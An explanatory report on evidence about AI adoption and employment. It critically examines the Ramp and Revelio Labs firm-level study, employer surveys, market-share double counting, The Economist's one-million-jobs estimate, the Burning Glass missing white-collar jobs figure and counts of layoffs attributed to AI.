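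Two other survey-based studies found no loss of work. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues studied more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States, using the adoption rates of similar US firms to estimate the effect of AI on European ones. Adoption raised labour productivity by 4% and did not reduce employment. Rockwool Foundation Berlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records up to December 2024. It found no effect on earnings or hours, either for workers who used chatbots or at firms that adopted them. Those records end about a year before Bonin and colleagues' data, and the gap in that data nearly doubled over the final year.

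### Employers' own estimates of AI's effect

Researchers can also ask employers about AI's effect on jobs instead of inferring it from employment records. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 734 US finance executives, conducted in late 2025 for a joint project of Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond. Firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their headcount by an average of 0.7% in 2026, while smaller firms expected an increase of 0.08%. The answers, weighted to represent the economy, implied about 502,000 fewer jobs (interval 262,000 to 741,000), or less than 0.4% of employment.

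Small firms gain and large firms lose in these answers, which fits the Ramp study's central estimates. But 0.08% is far smaller than 10%, and low spending doesn't fully explain the difference. The smaller firms' median planned AI spending for 2026 was $357 per employee, or about $30 a month, close to the $33.67 average for Ramp's high-intensity adopters, although the survey also counted costs such as training.

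Executives should know whether they hired people because of AI, a funding round or a new customer, so their answers are some evidence that AI caused little of the growth at heavy adopters. But executives could miss indirect effects. If AI helps a firm launch a product and the product's sales lead to hiring, an executive may credit the sales. Baslandze and colleagues found that productivity gains from AI were most closely linked to new products and reaching customers, which makes this error plausible.

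When asked which roles AI would replace, 50% of the executives said none, 44% described some replacement and 6% were unsure. The executives expected routine clerical work's share of employment to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028. Many clerical workers are not young or junior, so this is only indirect evidence on entry-level jobs.

The Census Bureau's survey also found few job losses. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their headcount, and 66% of users relied on AI only to help people with tasks. However, reductions were more common at firms that used AI in more business functions or invested more in using it. The Ramp study, by contrast, found that heavier adopters grew. Employees' use of AI in their own tasks had no significant link to reductions once the researchers accounted for investment and the number of business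 functions using AI.

*The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, reports that in an earlier Census survey about 27% of AI-using firms had replaced some of their workers' tasks with AI, but only about 5% had seen their headcount rise or fall. AI can therefore change workers' tasks a good deal before it changes how many people a firm employs.

Employers expect AI to affect employment more in the future than it has so far. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* summarizes an international survey of executives in which about 90% reported that AI had no effect on employment over the previous three years. About 60% expected no effect over the next three, and more expected cuts than growth. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes a similar pattern in the New York Fed's regional surveys, where very few firms had laid people off because of AI but more expected to.

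Survey answers about layoffs or reductions could also miss the change that Hosseini and Lichtinger and the Danish researchers both found, because an employer that leaves a junior post empty after someone resigns may not think of it as a job lost to AI.

The table compares the main results:

| Source | How it identifies AI use | Firms covered | Total employment | Junior employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
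| Kharazian and colleagues | AI payments | US customers of Ramp | Up at high-intensity adopters, no clear change at others | Up at high-intensity adopters, no clear change at others |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Integrator job advertisements | US firms, mostly larger adopters | No separate estimate | Down |
| Revelio Labs tracker | Integrator job advertisements | US firms that hire regularly | Up | Up, but far less than senior |
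| *Payrolls to Prompts* | AI payments at users of freelancers | US customers of Ramp | Not measured; freelance spending down | Not measured |
| Rice and Guerrini | Earnings calls | Listed firms worldwide | Slower growth | Not measured |
| Bonin and colleagues | Official survey | Danish firms | Below trend at small adopters, on trend at large ones | Down most among young graduates |
| Baslandze and colleagues | Executives' estimates | US firms | Slightly down overall, slightly up at small firms | Not measured |
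| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | Employers' reports | US firms | Reductions at 2% of firms | Not measured |

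## Whether adopters grow at the expense of other firms

Most of these studies compare employment at AI users with employment at other firms. A gap can open because AI users add jobs, other firms lose them, or both. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who co-wrote the payroll study of young workers, raised this problem on X in June 2026, as Herrera reported. He wrote that adopters "may grow by gaining market share from non-adopters", so their employment could rise while exposed occupations shrink across the economy.

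Kharazian replied that the study found neither job gains nor broad job loss outside the high-intensity group. This is some evidence against an extreme version of the objection, that heavy AI users grow while all other firms shrink. The median never-adopter was still growing. So was the median high-intensity adopter in the year before it adopted AI, when many of these firms served as comparison firms.

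The reply is much weaker against a milder version of the objection, because high-intensity adopters are so small. Their estimated gain is about 4,500 jobs, while the never-adopters in the sample employed about 1.65 million people. If all of those jobs had come from never-adopters, their headcount would have been only 0.3% lower, a difference too small to notice.

The finding for low-intensity adopters is also relative to comparison firms, so the estimate would still be zero if heavy AI users had taken 2% of the jobs in each group. A competitor that went out of business would have dropped out of the data.

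### The same gap with and without new jobs

Suppose two rival firms employ 100 people each and would have stayed that size without AI. One adopts AI, wins some of its rival's customers and hires five people, while the rival loses five. The adopter now has 105 employees and the rival 95, a gap of 10.5%, or 0.100 log points. That is almost the same as the study's estimate of 0.097, even though the two firms together still employ 200 people.

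Other outcomes would produce much the same gap:

| What happens after one firm adopts AI | Adopter | Rival | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adopter takes the rival's customers | 105 | 95 | 200 | 10.5% |
| The adopter finds new customers | 110 | 100 | 210 | 10.0% |
| The whole market grows | 116 | 105 | 221 | 10.5% |
| Both firms shrink, the rival by more | 95 | 86 | 181 | 10.5% |

The total ranges from 19 jobs lost to 21 gained. The firm-level estimate can't tell these cases apart, because it measures only a difference:

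estimated gap = AI's effect on the adopter − AI's effect on the comparison firm

Difference-in-differences normally assumes that the second term is zero, meaning that one firm's adoption doesn't affect another firm's headcount. That assumption fails when firms compete. In the first row, the adopter's true gain is 5%, but the estimate is twice as large because it also includes the rival's loss.

The double counting is smaller when an adopter has many rivals. If an adopter and its ten rivals each start with 100 employees, and the adopter takes one job from each rival, the adopter ends up with 110 employees and each rival with 99. The estimated gap is 11%, close to the adopter's true gain of 10%, but total employment is still 1,100. So even a nearly accurate estimate of the adopter's growth doesn't show whether AI created jobs.

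### Future adopters as competitors

Kharazian and colleagues compared adopters with later adopters and adjusted for sector, which makes the firms in the comparison more likely to be competitors. Two small software companies that both eventually spend heavily on AI may well sell to the same customers. If the first takes business from the second before the second adopts AI, the study's estimate includes both the first company's gain and the second's loss.

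Most comparison firms probably aren't direct rivals, though. Even within the information sector, a maker of payroll software doesn't compete with a podcast studio. The study's other comparison also suggests that double counting is limited. The headcount gap is 10.2% when adopters are compared with future adopters, and about 12.5% when they are compared with never-adopters. If future adopters were losing more business than never-adopters, the first gap should be larger than the second. This evidence is weak because never-adopters were already growing more slowly.

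Losses at the comparison firms therefore probably don't inflate the 10% estimate much. But if an adopter's rivals are mostly outside the comparison group, the study can't detect what happens to them.

### A precedent from French factories

Something like Brynjolfsson's scenario has happened with industrial robots. In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) studied 55,390 French manufacturers, 598 of which adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters increased their employment, but at the expense of competitors, and the overall association between robot adoption and employment was negative.

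The robotics site Robohub reports that hours worked at adopters rose by 10.9%, while a 20-percentage-point increase in robot use was associated with a 3.2% fall in employment across an industry. If adopters had a fifth of an industry's jobs, about their share of French manufacturing, and increased them by 10.9%, the other firms would have had to cut about 6.7% of their jobs for total employment to fall by 3.2%.

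Anyone who looked only at the French adopters would have concluded that robots created jobs. But those adopters were large manufacturers whose robots replaced production workers, whereas a small software company that uses AI to launch a new product may be more likely to enlarge its market.

It is hard to tell how much AI enlarges markets, even from experiments. In the field experiments in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), AI tools increased sales at an online retailer. But some of the extra sales may have replaced purchases that customers would otherwise have made later or in another product category. According to the paper, the effects could also change once competing platforms use similar tools.

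### Job postings by industry

Adding up employment across an industry avoids part of the problem. If one accounting firm hires five people and a rival loses five, employment in accounting doesn't change, and a study of whole industries would correctly find no effect.

Federal Reserve Board economists Liu and Webber took this approach with online job advertisements in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (2026). They used the Census Bureau's business survey to measure AI use in 72 industries, then tested whether industries with more AI use posted fewer jobs 1, 3, 6 or 12 months later. The data run from September 2023 to November 2025.

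They found no sign of a reduction. Their coefficients translate into these differences in job postings for an industry where AI use is 10 percentage points higher:

| Months after AI use | Difference in postings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.5% | −0.7% to +7.8% |
| 3 | +2.9% | −1.6% to +7.6% |
| 6 | −0.3% | −3.9% to +3.4% |
| 12 | +5.1% | −1.6% to +12.2% |

About 10% of businesses used AI on average, so the table roughly compares an average industry with one that used no AI. The results are evidence against large job losses in industries that use AI, but they are too imprecise to rule out small ones. The French robot figures imply a 1.6% fall in employment for each 10-percentage-point increase in robot use. Employment and job postings aren't directly comparable, but a fall of that size is well within the six-month interval.

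Liu and Webber also compared about 1.05 million individual firms, using the share of a firm's earlier job postings that required AI skills as a sign of adoption. Firms with a higher share advertised slightly more jobs over the next six months, but the difference had disappeared by 12 months. Even if AI had caused the whole difference, it would have raised postings by only 0.04% to 0.13% in 2025. By contrast, the headcount gap for Ramp's high-intensity adopters was still widening after a year, which suggests that those firms are unusual.

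The industry results also have limits. An advertising agency can lose work to a software company in another industry, and customers who save money on a cheaper product can spend it elsewhere and create jobs there. An industry might also both use more AI and hire more people because investors are investing heavily in it. The authors raise this last possibility themselves and don't interpret their results as causal.

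### Whether exposed occupations are shrinking

Liu and Webber acknowledge that total postings can hold steady while employers replace ads for copywriters with ads for salespeople. Their study therefore doesn't test the second half of Brynjolfsson's objection, that exposed occupations may be shrinking. Testing that would require counting jobs by occupation across all firms, both adopters and the rivals they may be taking business from.

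In *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?*, Audoly, Guerin and Topa (2026) did this for job postings and found little indication that postings for exposed occupations had fallen disproportionately since ChatGPT's release. Their exposure score depends on how people actually use AI and is higher when people mostly use it to automate a task (New York Fed, 2026).

Newer evidence is less reassuring. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) finds that job postings grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps on their own. This held even after controlling for three older measures of AI exposure. Revelio's tracker also shows fewer postings for highly exposed occupations than for the least exposed ones.

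Employment in exposed occupations has not clearly fallen. It grew in the payroll data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used, though more slowly than employment overall. But their main sample leaves out any firms that closed after losing customers to a competitor. They note that employment in this sample grew faster than in national statistics, possibly because the sample includes only surviving firms. The differences between occupations were similar when they allowed firms to enter and leave the sample.

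### Losses and gains across listed companies

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues tried to measure both job losses in exposed roles and growth at firms that use AI. They searched online profiles for employees who built AI applications at listed US companies, then matched each application to the tasks it could perform. The data end in 2023, so they mostly cover older kinds of AI, such as systems for modelling financial risk.

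Growing firms may choose to adopt AI, so the researchers used firms' past recruitment to separate the effect of AI from growth that would have happened anyway. State Street and BNY Mellon, for example, are similar financial companies that historically hired from different universities. If State Street's usual universities later produced more AI specialists, it could adopt AI more easily for reasons unrelated to its growth prospects. With this method, the researchers estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use raised a firm's employment growth by 6.8 percentage points over five years.

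This comparison handles the funding-round problem better than the Ramp study does, but it doesn't solve the market-share problem. State Street and BNY Mellon compete for some of the same clients. If AI helped State Street win business from BNY Mellon, the comparison would again count both State Street's gain and BNY Mellon's loss.

AI reduced demand for exposed roles within firms, but two things offset much of the loss. Employees could spend more time on other tasks when AI could do only a few of their role's tasks, and firms that used AI grew faster. Within the same firm, employment in highly exposed, well-paid occupations fell by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed ones. Across firms, their share of employment rose slightly because they were more common at growing firms.

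Hampole and colleagues measure each occupation's employment growth relative to the average, so the gains and losses in these results add up to zero whether total employment rises or falls. Suppose employment of financial analysts grows by 1% and employment of lawyers by 7%. If the two groups are the same size, the average is 4%, so analysts are three percentage points below it and lawyers three points above. The relative results would be the same if employment of analysts had fallen by 9% and employment of lawyers by 3%.

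Murray's MIT Sloan summary, *How artificial intelligence impacts the US labor market*, says AI had not caused major changes in total employment by December 2023. That may be true, but the study can't establish it.

In the study, food preparation and serving jobs illustrate how non-adopters can lose out. AI could do few of the tasks in these jobs, but they still fell by an estimated 4.6% relative to the average because their employers rarely used AI and grew more slowly. The same relative decline would appear if restaurants had been unaffected and AI users had simply grown, so it doesn't show that AI users took customers from restaurants.

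### How to settle the question

A more direct test would look for losses at the competitors of AI users. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) proposes testing whether firms with little exposure to AI do worse when rivals in the same industry and province are more exposed. So far the paper has applied its methods only to simulated data, so it doesn't yet provide evidence about real firms.

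Revelio could run a similar test, because it has headcount data on far more firms than use Ramp. It could group close competitors, such as makers of dental software, and measure how employment changed across each group and among its non-adopters as other members adopted AI. The groups would need to be much narrower than the study's sectors and include firms that opened or closed.

Ramp's payment records show which suppliers each Ramp customer pays, so Ramp could also check whether an adopter's new customers had recently stopped paying one of the adopter's competitors. This would cover only sales to other Ramp customers, but it would measure market share directly.

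Neither test would fully solve the problem that markets with fast-growing demand may also adopt AI sooner, but an experiment could. Researchers could give AI tools and training to half the bookkeeping firms in some randomly chosen towns, and to none in other towns. If the firms with AI grew by 5% relative to firms in the other towns, and their local rivals shrank by 5%, AI would have moved jobs without creating any. If the rivals stayed the same size, the growth would be new employment, at least within bookkeeping.

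This would work for businesses that serve local customers. It would be much harder for software companies, which sell across the country or the world, and the Ramp study found its clearest growth in the information sector. For those firms, researchers would have to randomise across product categories instead of towns, or use records covering nearly all employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the ideal data as frequent records of all employment, with each worker's age and occupation. Researchers would also need data on each employer's AI spending.

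## How the study was reported and the September 2026 "jobs boom" claim

Most people learned of the Ramp and Revelio Labs study from a headline or summary, and these vary a lot in accuracy, even among those the authors wrote. The paper's abstract is fairly careful. In it, Kharazian and colleagues attribute almost all of the growth to high-intensity adopters, and mention that adopters were already growing faster than other firms and that the sector gains were mostly in information. They go further in the conclusion, where they write that some chief executives blame layoffs on AI "even though our firm-level evidence says the opposite".

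The study doesn't contradict executives who blame AI for layoffs, because it measured headcount, not layoffs. A firm that lays off 10 people and hires 12 has still grown. These executives also tend to run large companies, such as Oracle, which tied thousands of layoffs to AI in a June filing, as Herrera reported. The growth in the study came from firms with an average of 27 employees.

Kharazian's first takeaway in the launch post is that firms adopting AI grow headcount by 10.2%, and the post then adds that high-intensity adopters account for all of this growth. The 10.2% figure is for high-intensity adopters alone, and the average for all adopters is about 2.5%. Read literally, the post makes 10.2% the average for all adopters, which would require high-intensity adopters to have about 36% more staff than comparable firms, since the other adopters showed no growth.

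The post's page description, which search engines can show under a link, reads "firms that adopt AI grow employment by 10%" without that qualification. The title in the browser tab is more accurate, since it attributes the extra hiring to heavy adopters. The post also leaves out the pre-period flags for high-intensity adopters, which the paper reports.

### What the press coverage kept and left out

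On launch day, Wood's *AI Isn't Killing Jobs* (2026) repeated the claim in the post's title and added that the heaviest AI users were "leading a hiring boom". That boom comes to about 4,500 jobs, or fewer than three per firm. The article is more careful than its headline. Wood reported that low-intensity adopters had no significant change and that gains were concentrated in the information sector, and described the wider labour market as "steady rather than booming".

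Other headlines also left out important qualifications. Hale (2026) mentioned the delay in the headline, *New report claims companies which embrace AI also add more workers (eventually)*, but mentioned high-intensity adopters only in the summary. TechRepublic's headline, *Data From 21,000 Firms Reveals AI Spending Is Creating Jobs, Not Killing Them*, presents AI spending as the cause of the growth, which the study couldn't establish.

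HCAMag gave more detail than most short news items would, including that the comparison firms adopted AI later. But it described the 10.2% as growth in "white-collar headcount" and said the research covered only white-collar workers. The study estimated total headcount, and its sample includes builders, hotels and manufacturers, although online profiles cover office workers better than other workers.

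In August, Herrera's article for Fortune included Brynjolfsson's objection about market share and noted that the heaviest adopters were small firms that might have been growing anyway. It also reported that the bottom two-thirds of adopters "saw no headcount growth at all", which misreads the study. The study found no significant difference between these firms and later adopters, and both groups could have been growing. The median low-intensity adopter had grown by 5.4% in the year before it adopted AI.

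The shortest version came in September, when Noah Smith wrote on Noahpinion that companies adopting more AI "tend to hire humans rather than replacing them". The table shows where four of the paper's qualifications survived:

| Qualification | Kept in | Missing or wrong in |
|---|---|---|
| Only high-intensity adopters had significant growth | Launch post, Wood, HCAMag, Herrera | Launch post's page description, Noahpinion |
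| Information was the only sector with a significant gain | Wood and HCAMag, approximately | Launch post, Herrera, Noahpinion |
| The growth is relative to firms that adopted later | HCAMag | Herrera, Noahpinion |
| Adopters were already growing faster | Launch post, HCAMag, Herrera | Noahpinion |

According to SmarterX's *True or False*, the study quickly became a "favorite data point" for people who argue that AI isn't killing jobs. SmarterX countered with the rise in unemployment among recent graduates and a loss of 28,000 technology and finance jobs a month. The study and these figures can both be correct, because a few thousand small firms can grow while their industries shrink.

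### The Economist's estimate of one million jobs

A different kind of evidence appeared in early September 2026. In The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here*, the magazine estimated that AI had created about one million US jobs, compared with roughly 200,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI since mid-2023. It didn't cite the Ramp study. Its main evidence was a set of counts covering the whole country:

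| Jobs | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 320,000 above trend | Five industries involved in building and equipping data centers, since 2023 | The Economist |
| 730,000 above trend | Engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists, since 2022 | The Economist |
| Nearly 500,000 | Data-center jobs created from 2023 to 2025 | LinkedIn |
| 640,000 | New AI-specific jobs from 2023 to 2025 | LinkedIn |
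| About 1 million | Professional jobs that would not exist without AI | Burning Glass Institute |

The Economist didn't show how it reached one million, but its two figures add up to 1.05 million. LinkedIn's two add up to about 1.1 million, and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, has a similar number.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks. The Burning Glass count covers only professional jobs, so it should be compared with the 730,000 or the 640,000, not with a total that includes electricians. The count also comes from a database that relies mostly on LinkedIn career histories, so it isn't independent of LinkedIn's own count.

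The Burning Glass figure of one million AI jobs is also hard to reconcile with the institute's own percentage. Gad Levanon, its chief economist, estimated that about 1% of professional jobs are AI jobs. That would require 100 million professional jobs, or nearly two-thirds of US payroll employment. The institute may be counting everyone in its career database as a professional. A later report that it co-wrote put white-collar employment at about 31.9 million, and 1% of that would be about 320,000.

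Counts of AI jobs also don't show how many jobs are new. If a company changes a software engineer's title to "AI engineer", the number of AI jobs rises by one and the company's headcount stays the same. The same happens if it hires an AI engineer instead of replacing a marketing analyst who left.

### What "above trend" assumes

The Economist's own figures avoid the problem of job titles by comparing growth rates:

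jobs above trend = employment now − employment at the start × (1 + growth of the comparison group)

The calculation compares the data-center industries with broader trends in construction and manufacturing, and the technical professions with professional employment overall. It assumes that without AI, each group would have grown at the same rate as its comparison group. This is the parallel-trends assumption again, but here there are only two groups of workers and no published check of their earlier trends.

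Suppose the number of technical professionals grew from 5 million in 2022 to 5.5 million now, while professional employment as a whole grew by 4%. At that rate, there would be 5.2 million technical professionals, so 5.5 million is 300,000 above trend. That difference could be a poor estimate of the jobs AI created, for at least two reasons.

Technical jobs may have been growing faster than other jobs anyway. If they grew one percentage point a year faster before ChatGPT and would have kept doing so without it, that would account for about 175,000 of the 300,000 jobs over three and a half years.

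AI might also have reduced employment in the comparison group. If AI replaced enough writers and analysts to cut professional employment growth from 4% to 1%, expected employment in the technical professions would be only 5.05 million. Actual employment would then be 450,000 above trend, and the estimate of jobs created by AI would be 150,000 higher only because AI had destroyed jobs elsewhere.

The same thing can happen in construction. When an electrician leaves a housebuilder for a data-center contractor, employment falls in one group and rises in the other, so the data-center industries move further above trend even though total employment is unchanged.

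The Economist conceded that grid upgrades and factory building explain part of the 320,000, and that AI didn't create all of the 730,000 technical jobs. But the total reaches one million only if nearly all the jobs in both groups count. The estimate could also be too low in one respect, because it leaves out jobs that AI creates by making other professions cheaper to hire. The Economist gave paralegals and market-research analysts as possible examples. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of paralegals rose by about 11% and the number of market-research analysts by 6%, compared with about 2.5% for all workers.

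The comparison with 200,000 layoffs is the weakest part of the argument. The gains are measured against a trend, while the losses include only layoffs that a company announced and blamed on AI. Measuring losses against a trend too would add many more. By The Economist's own figures, since January 2023 employment has fallen by about 10% among customer-service workers and about 15% among secretaries and administrative assistants. If employment in these occupations had instead grown by 2.5%, then for every million jobs at the start, there would now be about 125,000 more in customer service and 175,000 more in secretarial and administrative work than there are.

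AI may not have caused those declines, or all of the growth in technical professions. The Economist judged the gains "more than enough" to offset weaker hiring in back-office roles, but gave no figure for the jobs lost that way. Its figure of one million is therefore a rough measure of growth in jobs close to the AI industry, not an estimate of AI's net effect on employment.

### Why data-center jobs say nothing about firms that use AI

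Building data centers has clearly created work. Goldman Sachs estimated that construction employment tied to data centers was 319,000 above trend, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported in December. The estimate had been 212,000 in June. (The December figure nearly matches The Economist's 320,000, but it covers only construction and starts in 2022, while The Economist's includes manufacturing and starts in 2023.)

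These jobs depend on how much technology companies spend on buildings and equipment, which is separate from AI's effect on the firms that use it. Suppose a bank buys AI software and leaves 20 posts empty. Its cloud provider needs more computing power and builds a data center, and the building contractor hires 20 electricians. Total employment is unchanged, but the contractor's growth doesn't show what happened at the bank. The contractor would have hired the same electricians if the bank had used AI to expand and taken on more staff, or if AI had proved useless and the provider had overestimated demand.

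A large increase in data-center jobs is therefore compatible with AI replacing many office workers. Replacing them could even create more construction work, because the AI systems doing their jobs would need computing power. Most of the construction work ends when the building is finished, as Lichtenberg points out, but the effects on the bank's staffing might only be starting by then.

The Ramp study classifies firms by whether they buy AI, so an electrical contractor that wires data centers but doesn't buy it would count as a never-adopter. If the contractor grew quickly, it would narrow the gap between adopters and never-adopters.

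### What Noah Smith's essay put together

In an essay published on Labor Day, 7 September, Smith used the Ramp study as evidence about companies and The Economist's estimate as evidence about new kinds of work and demand for construction. Smith also pointed out that the employment rate for people of prime working age was close to a record high. The essay reached a wide audience, and the same day Semafor's *AI is not yet driving US job losses* (2026) cited Smith and The Economist together.

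Unlike the Ramp study, The Economist's estimate covers the whole economy, including the companies that build AI and the contractors that work for them. The study instead has direct evidence on which firms bought AI and what happened to their headcount. Even together, they don't show whether ordinary employers that use AI are adding or cutting jobs. The Economist's figures don't address this question, and the study found no detectable change at low-intensity adopters, which employ about 95% of the workers at its adopting firms.

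The two figures also overlap. If a small AI startup that pays through Ramp hires ten software developers, those jobs can count towards both the growth at high-intensity adopters and the 730,000 technical jobs above trend. Even without this overlap, the study's estimated gain of 4,500 jobs would add little to the national total, since it is less than half a percent of one million.

Smith considered the evidence on AI and hiring "clearer" at company level than at industry level, but cited only the Ramp study. Other company-level studies point the other way, which makes the evidence less clear than Smith suggested. Bonin and colleagues found employment below its projected path at small Danish firms that used AI, and Rice and Guerrini found slower growth at listed companies that used it.

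The essay's survey evidence is more balanced. It comes from a Census Bureau survey that the economist Alex Tabarrok had written about. Among firms using AI, 44% used it to supplement employees' existing work, 10% reported that it performed a task an employee used to do, and 11% reported that it had introduced a task nobody had been doing. Among the minority of firms that reported a change in total employment, increases were more common than decreases. Smith acknowledged that this comparison counts companies rather than jobs, so cuts at a few large employers could outweigh increases at many small ones.

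Smith also cited a paper by Hartley and colleagues on fears of job loss. People in occupations more exposed to AI were more likely to expect AI to replace them, but the researchers found no link between exposure and actual job loss. This is useful evidence against a wave of layoffs, but it is less informative about people employers never hired, and the later figures suggest that reduced hiring matters more than layoffs.

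### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

In November, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if pre-pandemic growth had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers concluded that the gap came from employers not hiring, rather than from layoffs.

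The Burning Glass Institute also supplied The Economist's count of one million AI jobs, and the two figures can both be correct. For example, a bank that hires two AI engineers and leaves five analyst jobs unfilled has created two AI jobs but has three fewer white-collar employees.

The 1.5 million figure also depends on a trend. The researchers extended the 2005–2019 growth trend to the present, which gives 33.4 million white-collar jobs, and compared this with the actual 31.9 million. A little under half of the gap is the decline since April 2023. The rest is projected growth that didn't happen.

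Small changes to that trend add up over seven years. If factors unrelated to AI slowed white-collar employment growth by about 0.65 percentage points a year after 2019, they would account for the whole gap. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring surge may explain part of it. April 2023 also came only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised their work around AI.

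The figure is therefore no better a measure of jobs lost to AI than one million is of jobs created. The difference between the two shows how much the choice of comparison matters. The Economist found a surplus when it compared technical jobs with professional employment since 2022, a period of weak white-collar employment, while the Burning Glass report found a shortage when it compared white-collar jobs with their own earlier growth.

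The report found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while in the broader economy it had hardly changed. This difference is harder to explain by a general slowdown, but those industries may have had other reasons to hire fewer beginners.

### Layoff counts and the November jobs report

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers let go of roughly 1.7 million workers in a typical month, according to The Economist. Even if every layoff attributed to AI had permanently removed a white-collar job, they would explain only about 14% of the Burning Glass gap.

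The count could be wrong in either direction. Herrera writes that some companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because it makes them look forward-thinking, while others avoid mentioning AI for fear of a public backlash. The count also excludes hiring freezes and jobs left empty after someone resigns. In June, Goldman used its own model to estimate AI's net drag on employment in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month, more than twice the average number of announced layoffs.

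Monthly counts of announced job cuts attributed to AI are also volatile. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 in May 2026, about 40% of all announced cuts that month, but only 1,265 in October. The fall might mean that AI is displacing fewer people, or just that fewer companies want to attribute cuts to it.

Despite the low October figure, Goldman economist Sarah Dong wrote that AI's impact on the labour market had become "increasingly visible in recent months" (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). Goldman saw weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. It also found that sectors with higher AI adoption had weaker payroll growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment. The link is statistically significant, but sectors that adopt AI quickly also differ in other ways,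 such as how much they hired during the pandemic.

The monthly jobs reports can't settle the "jobs boom" claim. The Economist opened its case for a boom with the 162,000 jobs employers added in August. But the report for July had shown a loss of 23,000, and the one for November showed a loss of 6,000. AI is only one of many influences on these totals, and the government often revises them by tens of thousands.

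The details of the November report fit the contrast between building AI and using it. Specialist contractors for non-residential buildings added 8,800 jobs, and makers of metal products, computers and electronics added 6,500. Without these industries, the total loss would have been about 21,000 jobs, though they also do plenty of work unrelated to data centers.

Companies have historically delayed layoffs from automation until downturns, according to research by Goldman's Joseph Briggs that Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. In its outlook for 2027, Goldman forecasts that AI displacement will grow only in later years, according to Cameron (2026) in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*. If Briggs is right, low layoff counts during an expansion are weak evidence about what AI will eventually do to jobs. The Ramp study's data include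 no recession, so they can't show whether heavy AI users would cut more staff than other firms when sales fall.
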